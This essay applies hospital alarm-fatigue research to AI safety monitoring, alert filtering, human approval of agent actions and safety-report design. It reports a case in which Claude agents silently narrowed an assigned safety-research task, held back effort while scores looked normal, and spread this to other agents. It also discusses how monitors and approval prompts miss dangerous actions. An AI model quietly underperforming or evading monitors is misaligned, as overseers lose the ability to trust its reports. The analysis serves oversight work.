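In 2010, a patient's monitor at a prestigious American hospital gave several low heart rate alarms before the patient went into cardiac arrest and died. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, describe this case and then report their own count of alarms at another hospital, at the University of California, San Francisco.

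In 31 days in March 2013, the monitors of 461 patients in 77 intensive care beds produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. At that rate, a nurse looking after two patients would hear about two and a half of their alarms every ten minutes, more than the one or two recommended for a refinery operator. Nurses also hear the alarms of other patients nearby.

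Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 of the alarms by hand and judged 88.8% of them false. They checked only six types of heart rhythm alarm, so 88.8% is not the false alarm rate for all 2.5 million. *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise* (Hu, 2019) reports that only 3.3% of the alarms for one slow rhythm were correct, compared with 68.7% of those for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping blood. A nurse who knew only the average would greatly underestimate how often ventricular fibrillation alarms are real. A company should likewise report the share of real alerts for each type separately.

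Even a real alarm may need no response. Of 168 real alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to warrant treatment. An AI company that counts its "confirmed" alerts should also count how many led to action.

Some of the noise came from the hospital's own settings. The hospital had made five rhythm alarms audible that the manufacturer had set to appear as silent messages, and it had lowered the upper limit for heart rate from 150 to 130. Each change may have seemed prudent by itself, just as each new alert on an AI dashboard will seem useful to whoever asked for it.

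Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not record how nurses responded to them. Sowan, Tarriela and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms*, surveyed all 39 nurses in a cardiac and transplant unit in the south-western United States. Almost all (98%) agreed that nuisance alarms reduce trust and lead staff to switch alarms off when they shouldn't. Only 34% agreed that staff respond quickly, compared with 66% in a national survey of hospital staff. These opinions make alarm fatigue plausible but do not measure it. They also come from a single unit, where the monitors had been installed ten weeks earlier and the nurses found them hard to use.

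### Whether false alarms always do this

*Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) describes a laboratory experiment in which alarms interrupted students during a demanding task. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten students matched their response rate to these odds, answering roughly half the alarms if half were true.

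Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are real works badly for anyone who can't tell which ones are real. If a quarter of alarms are real, someone who answers a random quarter of them will, on average, miss three-quarters of the real ones and waste most responses on false ones. It is better to answer every alarm if catching the real ones matters enough to justify the false ones, and otherwise to remove the alarm.

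Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) compared false alarms with misses in *On the independence of compliance and reliance*. Students tracked a target while watching for faults, with help from an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. An aid that raised false alarms hurt overall performance more than one that missed faults. Misses mainly made the students less willing to relax while the aid was silent. False alarms did that and also made them less willing to act on the aid's warnings.

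Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined 495 warnings to real air traffic controllers that two aircraft were getting too close. Of these warnings, 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they were ignoring real ones or responding more slowly.

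The most likely explanation is that controllers can see the aircraft on their own screens. They often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came, so the alert was a second check, and they could dismiss a false one because they already understood the situation. The students had much less information. The controllers' alerts were also right more often than the hospital alarms, and two aircraft that come fairly close are worth checking even if they would have missed each other. Since the researchers observed working centres instead of assigning false alarm rates at random, other differences between the centres could also have hidden an effect.

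People who review AI alerts are in between the students and the controllers. Like the students, they usually first learn of a problem from an alert, because no one can follow millions of conversations. But they can check the alert by opening the conversation, which takes minutes rather than the seconds a controller needs. Whether they stay careful probably depends on whether they have time to check, and therefore on how many alerts they get.

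### Why most alerts about rare harm are false

Suppose a model has 10 million sessions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Both figures would look excellent in a system card.

The monitor will flag 95 harmful sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones, which is 0.1% of the other 9,999,900. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged sessions that are harmful, is 95 out of 10,095, or 0.9%. A reviewer who opens alerts in random order will read about 106 for each real one.

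Raising the detection rate would hardly help. Even if the monitor caught all 100 harmful sessions, still only 1% of alerts would be real. To make half the alerts real, the company would have to cut the false positive rate by a factor of 100, to about 1 in 100,000.

The share of alerts that are real also depends on how common harm is, which is independent of the monitor's quality. If the company tests the same monitor on a set of sessions where half are harmful, 99.9% of its alerts will be real. An executive who sees that figure in a release report and expects it to hold after launch will overestimate the share by a factor of about 100. The dashboard should therefore show the share of live alerts that reviewers found to be real.

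The usual remedy is a second check before alerts reach a person. Suppose it keeps 90% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones. That leaves about 86 real and 500 false alerts, so about 15% of the 586 are real. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes 49 hours of work a day instead of 841, which requires a small team rather than a department. But the second check also discards about ten real cases, in addition to the five that the first monitor missed.

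Anthropic has reported results for a much stronger filter that it uses to monitor its own staff's work with its models. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the second stage cut false positives about 185-fold, but in two cases it lost most of the true positives. The last row of this table applies a filter of that strength to the invented traffic and assumes it keeps half the real alerts.

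| | Alerts a day | Real alerts | Share real | Harmful sessions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 10,095 | 95 | 0.9% | 5 |
| With the second check | 586 | 86 | 15% | 14 |
| With a 185-fold filter | 102 | 48 | 47% | 52 |

Reviewers would be happiest with the last row, because nearly half their alerts would be real and they would have time to read each one properly. But more than half of the harmful sessions would never reach them, and nothing on their screen would show this. A company that judges its monitoring only by the share of real alerts will keep tightening the filter, so the dashboard has to show an estimate of missed cases beside that share.

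Reviewers can get part of that estimate by reading a random sample of the alerts the filter rejects. If they read 100 a day for a month, they would expect to find about 3 real ones with the second check and about 14 with the stronger filter. That is enough to tell a fairly good filter from a bad one, but not to measure either precisely. The sample also excludes sessions that the first monitor never flagged.

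Hu sets a stricter standard for hospitals, where a system that suppresses false alarms must never suppress a real critical one. No filter with these error rates can meet that standard for every alert, but the company can send the most severe category of alerts straight to a person. Suppose that 20 of the 100 harmful sessions could cause irreversible harm, and that the first monitor puts 19 of them in the top category, along with 100 of its false alerts. If those 119 alerts skip the filter, reviewers get about 682 alerts a day instead of 586, and the filter can't discard any of those 19 sessions.

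### What the developers' counts leave out

The hypothetical rate of harm, 1 session in 100,000, may be close to what developers see in some settings. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in the summer of 2026 and found three security incidents, or about 1 in 47,000. With only three incidents, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 230,000. A monitor with a 0.1% false positive rate would have raised about 141 false alerts on those runs.

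A report needs to describe the runs in the denominator as much as the three incidents. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that the company had not fully explained which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, or whether it could confirm that there were no other incidents. If most of the runs gave the model no opportunity to cause an incident, the rate among the others was much higher than three in 141,006.

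OpenAI has published alert counts by severity from its monitoring of coding agents inside the company. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the system covered tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's steps on a task) over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and none triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious problems such as coherent scheming. Many of the 1,000 came from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system.

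That is about seven moderate alerts a day, which a small team can read carefully. This makes the system's alert load much more manageable than the hospital's. But OpenAI counted alerts by conversation and coverage by trajectory, so an outsider can't calculate an exact rate. The published figures also don't show how many of the 1,000 alerts were tests, how many of the others were real, or what anyone did about them, all of which an executive needs to know more than the total.

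OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately raised as a concern, along with others they had not raised. This is useful evidence that the monitor catches what people notice, but weaker evidence that it catches subtle problems, because employees are likely to report the obvious ones. *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents* calls the results strong because the monitor consistently outperformed employees' own reports, but that is a low standard if employees were not looking for problems.

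A fuller count would keep the tests apart from real use. With invented figures for everything except the total, it might read:

> Moderate alerts, five months: 1,000. Deliberate tests: 700. Real problems: 60, of which 25 led to a change. False alerts: 240.

Excluding alerts triggered by staff tests, 60 of 300 alerts were real, or 20%. If the company also knows how many tests its staff ran, it can divide the 700 test alerts by that number to get a detection rate for the tests.

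### How often people approve what an agent asks to do

Some products show alerts to the customer. By default, Claude Code used to ask users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 93% of requests at the time, according to an Anthropic figure cited in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

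A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading the requests. If 97% of requests are safe, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97% of them, and Anthropic itself says that most are probably routine. Testing whether people are paying attention requires showing them requests they should refuse.

In a test by Anthropic, testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, according to Hyrax, a software company's blog. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its rate did not fall as sessions went on.

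The drop in the testers' catch rate from 17% to 5% explains little of the failure, though it looks like alarm fatigue. If they had kept up their early rate throughout, they would have caught about 179 dangerous commands and missed 874, instead of the 910 they did miss. Even fresh testers let through five dangerous commands in six. They may have brought the habit of approving from earlier work, or they may not have recognised the danger in a line of code, and rest would fix neither problem.

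Anthropic used these results to justify making automatic approval the default for most individual and team customers, although the classifier let 116 dangerous commands through. It also reports that business customers who use automatic approval complete about 25% more code changes, so it had a commercial reason to favor automatic approval. The difference between 13.6% and 89% is too large for that incentive to explain, provided the commands resembled those that users meet in practice.

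Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests. People reject plans for many reasons, including taste, so the two figures don't measure the same kind of care. But they suggest that users engage more with an occasional question about the whole task than with frequent questions about single steps.

A safety report that lists "human approval" as a safeguard should give the share of planted dangerous requests that people caught. Based on Anthropic's figures, the entry would be "people caught 14% of dangerous commands in a test", and few executives would consider approval a main safeguard after reading that.

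### Reducing the number of alerts safely

Every way of reducing alerts can hide a real one. The best first step is the review described earlier, which removes any alert that lacks a response or an owner. Too many alerts may still remain, and each of the usual remedies suits a different kind of noise.

A monitor can delay an alarm until a condition has lasted for a set time. Drew and colleagues recommend adjustable delays for several hospital alarms, because brief spikes set off many alarms that needed no action. But a delay leaves less time to respond. In the earlier example of a filling vessel, the operator had 15 minutes, so a five-minute delay would leave ten. An AI company can reasonably wait an hour to see whether a rise in over-refusals lasts, but it should not delay an alert about an agent that is deleting files, since the harm may be complete before the delay ends.

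**Grouping repeats.** Patients with persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, repeatedly set off the same alarm. Drew and colleagues would sound it only when the condition starts and stops. If one account triggers 400 alerts in an afternoon, the dashboard can likewise show one line with a count. But a far more serious 401st alert could disappear into the group. The line should therefore show the most serious alert in the group, and it should return to the top of the list when that alert changes or the problem spreads to new accounts. Forty accounts doing the same thing may be a campaign, which a line that just says "repeat" would hide.

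Temporary silencing, which process engineers call shelving, mutes an alarm for a fixed time and then restores it automatically. The expiry is essential because the person who silences an alert during a busy night may be asleep when the reason for silencing it ends.

People who mute an alert also need to see when the mute will end. Sowan, Staggers and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, watched 30 intensive care nurses perform 40 common tasks on a monitor. Twenty-four paused a blood pressure alarm and 26 found how long the pause would last, but only 15 could deal with the cause of a false heart alarm. Those who succeeded took an average of 6 seconds to pause an alarm and 21 seconds to fix a false one. When silencing an alarm is easier than correcting it, busy people will silence it, so a company should make reporting a faulty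 alert rule as easy as muting the alert.

**Clearing stale alerts.** An alert that has been on the screen for three weeks makes new ones harder to find. Some hospital alarms sound until a clinician silences them. This ensures that somebody responds, but it also means that a patient brushing their teeth can set off a crisis alarm that doesn't stop by itself. Closing every alert after a week clears the screen but loses any case nobody has handled. A stale alert should instead go to its owner's manager, who either acts on it or records why no action is needed. If most alerts of one type need no action, that type should be reclassified as information rather than an alert.

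**Logging every suppression.** A delay, group, silence or closure is a decision not to show something to a person, so each one needs a record of who made it, why, and when it ends. The record should also count what the alert would have caught in the meantime. For example:

> The duty engineer has silenced the alert for mass account creation from 09:10 to 17:00 on Tuesday because a customer is running an approved test. The alert would have fired 212 times so far.

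If the customer's test involved only 50 accounts, the next engineer can see from the number 212 that something besides the test is happening. Without the count, the engineer would see only a reasonable explanation.

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Roughly 50,000 people had about 133 million exchanges there. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what would have been blocked.

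Anthropic later had a model scan the stored conversations, and it marked 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, 378 from deliberate tests, and 62 from other sources. Staff read all 62 of the others and 30 of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. But the company concluded that other gaps of the same kind were now more likely, and it raised its published rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

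The hospital monitors were better designed in this respect. When interference is too severe for a monitor to detect dangerous heart rhythms, it suspends detection and sounds a continuous foghorn tone, which staff cannot change to a silent message. Nurses may hate the noise, but it prevents them from mistaking suspended detection for a sign that the patient is well.

Counting alerts would also have exposed the gap at Anthropic. The platforms carried about 400,000 exchanges a day. A monitor with a false positive rate of 0.1% would raise around 400 false alerts a day, and even one with a thousandth of that rate would raise one every two or three days. Eleven months without an alert is therefore much stronger evidence of a broken monitor than of good behaviour. A company can estimate the minimum number of alerts it expects from each source in a week and treat a lower number as an alarm. It also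 needs a complete list of sources, since Anthropic's February report had not considered these platforms at all.

### When the scores look normal

A monitor can work properly and still show nothing while something goes wrong. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes such a case, which *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a software engineering blog, recounts in detail. Anthropic had given several Claude agents a safety research task that involved searching for new kinds of training data that could make a model misbehave. The agents shared a notebook and submitted results to an automated scoring system. The researchers mostly followed the scores, the results and the agents' summaries.

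One agent became concerned about the task. It acknowledged that the research was legitimate but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine existing ones. It wrote this decision in the notebook, and other agents read the entry and did the same. They had dropped the goal Anthropic had assigned them, but they kept submitting work, and the scores still looked normal.

Three days later, somebody thought progress was slower than expected, opened the notebook, and found the explanation there in plain words. The researchers could have seen it earlier, but they had no reason to look.

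The scores accurately measured the quality of the submitted results, and the refined techniques were good enough to score well. But the researchers took the scores as a sign that the agents were still doing the assigned work, much as the operators at Three Mile Island took a signal telling a valve to close as a sign that it had closed. A novelty score might have fallen on the first day, but to include one, the team would have had to foresee that agents might narrow the task without saying so.

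Mowshowitz argues that this was probably a failure of process rather than of the model's values. On this view, Claude had some reason to be uneasy about the task and should be allowed to refuse openly, so that people find out at once. That would help with a model that is willing to say it is uneasy. Anthropic's concern was broader, because the agents had held back effort on safety research without anyone noticing, and the behaviour had spread from one agent to another. On either reading, the dashboard needs to show an agent's refusal as an event.

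The case also bears on what an executive can conclude from an absence of alerts. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that many of Anthropic's arguments in the same risk report treat absence of evidence as evidence of absence. That reasoning is only as strong as the monitoring's ability to reveal the problem. Suppose an executive thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and a month passes without alerts. If the monitoring would reveal such a fault nine times in ten, the chance falls to about 1%. If it would reveal the fault only one time in five, the chance falls to about 8%. If the monitor was off, the chance remains 10%, although the dashboard looks the same in all three cases.

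The company can estimate which of these situations it is in by planting known cases and counting how many the monitor flags. A few successes prove little, since a monitor that catches all 12 planted cases in a week could still have a true detection rate of only 78%. Planted cases test only for problems that somebody has imagined, and nobody had imagined the one in the notebook. To find problems nobody has imagined, a person has to read some ordinary work that no alert has flagged. Anthropic's researchers could have found the problem in the notebook on the first day by reading one page of it.

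Such reading is easy to drop when everyone is busy, so the dashboard should show whether it happened. With the figures from the worked example and some invented ones, a weekly panel could read:

> Reviewers checked about 4,100 alerts for serious misuse, and 600 (15%) were real. The monitor caught all 12 planted cases. Reviewers also read 200 randomly chosen sessions and found no problems. One source sent fewer alerts than expected, and the head of monitoring must find out why by Thursday. Three alert rules are silenced, the longest until Friday at 17:00.

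In a quiet week, the first figure would be much lower, but the planted cases and the random sessions would still be there. If reviewers had read no sessions that week, the panel would show "none read" instead of "no problems".

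## Testing a report on its readers and correcting it

Most of the evidence so far about wording, charts and alerts comes from patients, students, nurses and plant operators. To find out whether the same designs help someone who approves an AI model, a company has to show drafts to suitable readers and check what they understood. Researchers have published at least two such tests on AI documents, but neither asked factual questions. One measured how well people argued for or against a system, and the other how well they thought they understood a score.

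### A short card against a longer report

In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) designed a card that summarises an AI system's risks, safeguards, benefits and data. They compared it with a longer, conventional report that covered the same content. Their 235 participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public, all living in the United States.

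Each participant read the card for one supermarket system and the report for the other. The systems were a checkout that recognises customers' faces and a car park camera that reads number plates. After each document, the participant wrote an email of 50 to 250 words supporting or opposing the system. Developers and compliance experts wrote to an ethics committee, and members of the public wrote to whoever had installed it. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

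| | Developers | Compliance experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email quality with the card (higher is better) | 3.53 | 3.59 | 2.92 |
| Email quality with the report | 2.17 | 2.31 | 1.91 |
| Average time with the card | 6 min 5 s | 7 min 24 s | 5 min 26 s |
| Average time with the report | 7 min 40 s | 9 min 55 s | 6 min 34 s |
| Preferred the card | 58% | 58% | 70% |

Across all participants, the average was 3.33 with the card and 2.12 with the report. In each group, the gap was between 0.9 and 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large for two documents with much the same content.

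The scoring probably favoured the card. An email needed more than two risks and more than two ways of reducing them to earn a 4. The card lists each risk beside its remedy, so a participant could do well on both criteria by copying a few rows. The researchers also left the choice to the participants, and emails for and against the systems scored almost the same. That is fair for a measure of argument, but the study can't show that the card led anyone to a better decision.

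Some participants thought the card was too simple for a complex decision. One developer suspected that "there may be something missing in the big picture", and a compliance expert wanted fuller explanations. The odds of preferring the card were about 40% lower among people who opposed a system than among people who supported one. Perhaps someone who intends to say no needs more detail to defend the decision. If so, giving executives only a card makes it harder for them to refuse a release. Bogucka and colleagues do not think cards can replace detailed reports.

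### A dashboard whose users said they understood it

Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, built a public dashboard around the four main risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The dashboard grades 18 models from F- to A+. The researchers recruited a convenience sample of 21 people, let them explore the dashboard freely, and asked them to rate 13 statements about it from 1 to 5.

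Twenty of the 21 users agreed that they understood what the score represents, and 20 agreed that it was clear whether a higher score was better. Only 10 agreed that they understood what the score does not represent. Twelve said they could tell a missing measurement from a poor result, and 12 thought the dashboard made clear that one overall score is not enough to call a company safe. Users therefore reported being least sure about the limits of the evidence, which matter a great deal in a release decision. The sample is too small to say how common this is, since 10 of 21 is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 28% to 68%.

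Self-reported understanding is weak evidence because people who have misread a display don't know they have. The operators at Three Mile Island would probably have said they understood the valve light. Some of the 20 confident users may have been wrong about the score, and some of the 11 who did not claim to understand its limits may simply have been more careful. Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only perceived understanding.

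The dashboard's data would make a good factual question. It can show a model's average score over several versions of each test item, or count only the model's worst response to each item. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B had nearly equal averages, 72.4 and 72.3, but scored 35.8 and 50.3 in the worst-case view. A tester could show someone only the averages and ask which model would better resist an attacker who rephrases a request many times. The right answer is that the averages can't show this, and anyone who picks a model has misunderstood the score, even if they feel confident.

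### What drug information shows about content and layout

Medical researchers have been asking readers factual questions for much longer. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin developed the drug facts box, a one-page table that gives a drug's benefits and harms in numbers. HealthDay's *Ads Featuring 'Drug Facts Box' Help Educate Consumers* describes two 2009 trials, with 231 and 219 adults, that compared the box with the usual small print in advertisements.

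In a study of drug facts boxes, 68% of people who saw the boxes chose the better of two heartburn drugs, compared with about 30% of those who saw standard advertisements, according to WNYC's *How Well Does A Drug Work?*. Dartmouth Medicine reported that 72% of people with the box correctly identified how much a heart drug reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% of people without it. Of those without the box, 65% overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

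These trials changed the content and the layout together, so they can't show which one helped. Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020) changed only the layout in *Risk communication in tables versus text*. They randomly gave 2,305 British adults the same facts about a treatment as either a table or plain text, then asked 12 questions with right answers. People with the table scored 0.39 standard deviations higher. When they answered from memory about six weeks later, the advantage was only 0.12. The table didn't change which treatment people recommended, how far they trusted the information, or how well informed they felt, so a survey that asked only whether people felt informed would have missed the improvement.

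In *Public Understanding of Risk and Benefit of Mifepristone*, Krishnamurti, White and colleagues (2025) randomly gave 311 people one of three information sheets about mifepristone, a drug used in abortions and miscarriages. The first was a one-page format proposed by the US Food and Drug Administration. The second kept that layout and added figures for benefits and risks, and the third was the manufacturer's longer leaflet.

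| | Easy to read (out of 5) | Right answers (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| One-page sheet | 4.21 | 5.40 |
| One-page sheet with figures | 4.25 | 6.34 |
| Manufacturer's leaflet | 3.63 | 5.50 |

All three sheets covered the subject of the seven questions. Readers found the two one-page sheets equally easy to read, but readers of the one with figures answered almost one more question correctly than readers of the plain one. The plain one-page sheet was much easier to read than the leaflet, but its readers knew no more than the leaflet's readers. An agency that judged the sheets by ease of reading would have seen no reason to add the figures.

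Adding figures improved scores by about 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.39 for changing text into a table. The subjects and questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a company should look for missing facts in its report before paying a designer to rearrange the existing ones.

### A test procedure

A company can combine the strengths of these studies in one test:

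1. Recruit readers who resemble the real decision-makers, such as board members and senior managers from other organisations. None of them should know the results already.
2. Write the questions and their right answers before drafting the versions. Readers should keep the report in front of them while they answer, as an executive could.
3. Ask each reader to approve the release, approve it with conditions or delay it, and to name the finding that mattered most.
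4. Prepare two versions of the same data that should lead to the same choice, and assign them at random. One might report 149 harmful responses in 10,000 against a limit of 200, and the other 98.51% harmless responses against a minimum of 98%. If one version gets many more approvals, its wording is influencing the decision, as in the framing experiments described earlier.
5. Give another group a version in which one result is over its limit. Most of these readers should refuse or delay the release.

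The last step is needed because a report could pass the fourth step by being so vague that everyone approves every model. The fourth step also requires versions that contain the same facts. The average and worst-case views of the EU dashboard would not qualify, because a reader could reasonably choose differently depending on which one they saw.

The questions should target mistakes that would matter. For the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, they might include:

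| Question | Right answer | Mistake it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Which model did people attack in the contest with 100,000 attempts? | Opus 4.8 | Crediting one model with another's result |
| Of 100 self-harm conversations through the API with no system prompt, how many did Fable 5 handle well? | 58 | Assuming that the claude.ai figure covers every use |
| Did METR find the upper limit of Mythos 5's ability in AI research? | No | Taking "consistent with" as confirmation |
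| Fable 5 helped with 149 harmful requests and Opus 4.8 with 121. Which did better? | Opus 4.8 | Reading a high number as good |

If several readers get a question wrong, the company should change the report, even if the right answer was on the page.

### How many readers a test needs

Suppose 30% of readers misread an important result, and the company hopes that a new version will cut this to 15%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of that size, and accepts the usual 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there. The standard approximation for the number of readers per version is:

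(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.30 − 0.15)² ≈ 118

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. A slightly more exact formula gives 121, so the company needs about 120 readers for each version, or 240 in total. Krishnamurti and colleagues paid each participant $10 for a 15-minute survey. At that rate, 240 readers would cost $2,400, a small expense for an AI company. Senior managers would cost far more and be harder to find. A sensible compromise is to test the wording on a large group of ordinary professionals and save the senior readers for questions about the decision.

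A company with only ten decision-makers can't measure such an improvement by testing the report on them. If five read the old version and five read the new one, the company would expect one or two people to misread the old version and at most one to misread the new one. Chance could easily produce or reverse that difference. Asking each person 12 questions gives 120 answers, but they provide less information than one answer from each of 120 readers, because someone who misreads one score is likely to misread similar ones.

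Ten people are still enough to discover most common mistakes. If 30% of readers would make a certain mistake, the chance that at least one of ten makes it is 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If 15% would make it, the chance is 80%. The company can therefore rewrite any passage that even one reader seriously misunderstands, then test the new wording on someone who hasn't seen the old one. If all ten answer correctly, the company still can't conclude that misreading is rare, because the true rate could be as high as 26%.

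The real decision-makers should take the test on the report for a past release, so that they don't form an opinion of the new model from a draft. Before deciding on the new model, each of them can write one sentence giving the most serious finding and another stating what nobody tested. A colleague then checks the sentences against the report and points out any mistakes. This works with any number of readers and catches misreadings in time to correct them.

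### Correcting a published report

No test catches every mistake, so a company also needs a way to correct its report. Anthropic puts a dated change log on the second page of its June card, with seven entries for 11 June and three for 25 June. The best entries give the old and new wording. One other entry mentions only "a minor error" in the description of a figure, so a reader who relied on that description can't tell what was wrong.

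The log also mixes important changes with trivial ones. The correction of the alignment rating from "low" to "very low" appears just above a repaired link, and the earlier list includes a switch to American spelling. One entry updates the card because Anthropic had changed how one of its safeguards worked, not because the card had been wrong. The log would be more useful if it put changes that could affect a decision first and marked each one as an error, a change to the product or new evidence.

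Outside evaluators revise their work too. In April 2026, Anthropic updated its card for Claude Mythos Preview, which had included findings from Eleos AI Research, to match the latest version of Eleos's report. A company that summarises someone else's findings should ask to be told when they change.

A log reaches only people who open the file again. Someone who saved the card on 9 June, or pasted a table into a memo, will keep using the old version. The company should therefore record who received the report for a decision and write to them directly. In the earlier worked example, suppose the first report had given the wrong figure for actions outside the agent's permissions. The notice might read:

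> The 3 May report said the agent acted outside its permissions in 1 of 1,000 tasks. The correct figure is 4, which is over the limit of 1. You approved the release on 5 May using the wrong figure. That approval is suspended, and the agent will run with restricted tools until you decide again.

The last sentence depends on a rule the company has agreed in advance, because nobody will want to reopen a decision about a product customers already use. If a correction moves a result over a limit that blocks release, the approval should lapse and temporary restrictions should apply. If the correction changes a rating or anything else in the summary, the person who approved the release should confirm or change the decision in writing within, say, three working days. Other corrections need only an entry in the log.

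The same rule should cover new evidence, such as the incidents behind the less favourable alignment rating in Anthropic's September card. An executive who had approved a release based on the earlier rating had just as much reason to reconsider.

### Who should check the report

A report's writers are likely to miss their own errors and omissions. For the June card, Anthropic asked an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to review a near-final draft of the alignment chapter. It gave the model access to many of its internal Slack channels, which contained most of the staff's discussion of the tests, and asked whether the draft misrepresented anything important or left out concerns that staff had raised.

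The model judged the chapter fair and added three cautions. The chapter did not describe every problem that staff had fixed during development. Commercial secrecy limited the detail in a few places. Staff had expected some of the setbacks because of decisions to improve the model in other ways, but the chapter did not explain those decisions.

The review had obvious weaknesses. The model wrote about "my alignment properties", although it was reviewing a different model, Mythos 5. When Anthropic did not tell it to avoid earlier reviews, it found its own earlier work and wrote something very similar. Anthropic called the final review broadly reasonable but "slightly warmer or more positive" than the model's own list of possible concerns seemed to justify. Printing that list beside the review would have let readers judge whether the tone was justified.

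Anthropic also told the model not to search for small mistakes and showed it only one chapter, so it had little chance of noticing that the summary and another chapter gave different alignment ratings.

Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, used only published documents to compare the June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* complains that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, and that Anthropic reported safety setbacks "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". The researchers found similar problems at the other companies, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more about comparisons with competitors and about test material that had leaked into training data.

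The section on hidden instructions supports the complaint about headlines. Anthropic's summary highlights the best result so far on an outside test of these attacks, but omits a poor result from the company's own browser test. In that test, with the safeguards then in use, 6.5% of attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded, compared with 0.5% for Opus 4.8. The summary also doesn't mention that Anthropic developed new safeguards that stopped every attack in the browser test, and planned to deploy them.

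Simula also highlights the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. Claude Mythos Preview had praised the draft for presenting the institute's findings in full. Both reviewers can be right, because the finding is in the chapter but missing from the summary's paragraph on alignment. Simula's article is also at fault for giving the ratio without the underlying rates.

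Reviewers who go beyond the published card and test the public product run into its safeguards. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators who used the API got a refusal when a safeguard was triggered. They had to decide whether to count the refusal as a failure or let Opus 4.8 answer instead, and they could not test Mythos 5.

Late in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave some evaluators much more access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

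These evaluators are best placed to find missing tests and weak methods, but they depend on the company for access and may grow reluctant to annoy it. Those agreements are too new to show whether that will happen. A company would do well to have an AI reviewer check for inconsistencies and omissions, evaluators with access check the quality of the tests, and outsiders without access check the wording, since outsiders read the report much as the public does. The decision-maker should receive the reviewers' own words, with a note of what each reviewer could see.

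### Whether presentation is the real problem

This work on readers may distract from more serious problems. OpenAI had no sycophancy test for GPT-4o, and a clearer report would not have supplied one. Readers can also understand the result of a bad test perfectly and still make a bad decision. EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, a guide to the evaluation database described earlier, advises readers to pay more attention to the documentation and independence behind a score than to the score itself.

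The objection is right about priorities. If a company has to choose between adding a missing test and improving the layout, it should add the test. But it rarely has to choose, because a test on readers costs very little compared with a safety evaluation. Clear presentation cannot improve weak evidence, but it can expose it. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a review co-written by Woloshin, includes a facts box for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. The box shows patients that the two main trials, taken together, found no meaningful benefit over a placebo for memory, reasoning or functioning, and gives figures for brain swelling or bleeding. Similarly, if a safety report makes clear that nobody tested for sycophancy, an executive can at least ask for the test.

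A company that wants to release a model has an incentive to skip the reader test, or to ignore its results when readers hesitate. A board or regulator could reduce this by requiring the test and choosing some of the questions. The company would then have to show that the report's readers could find the main reason against the release.

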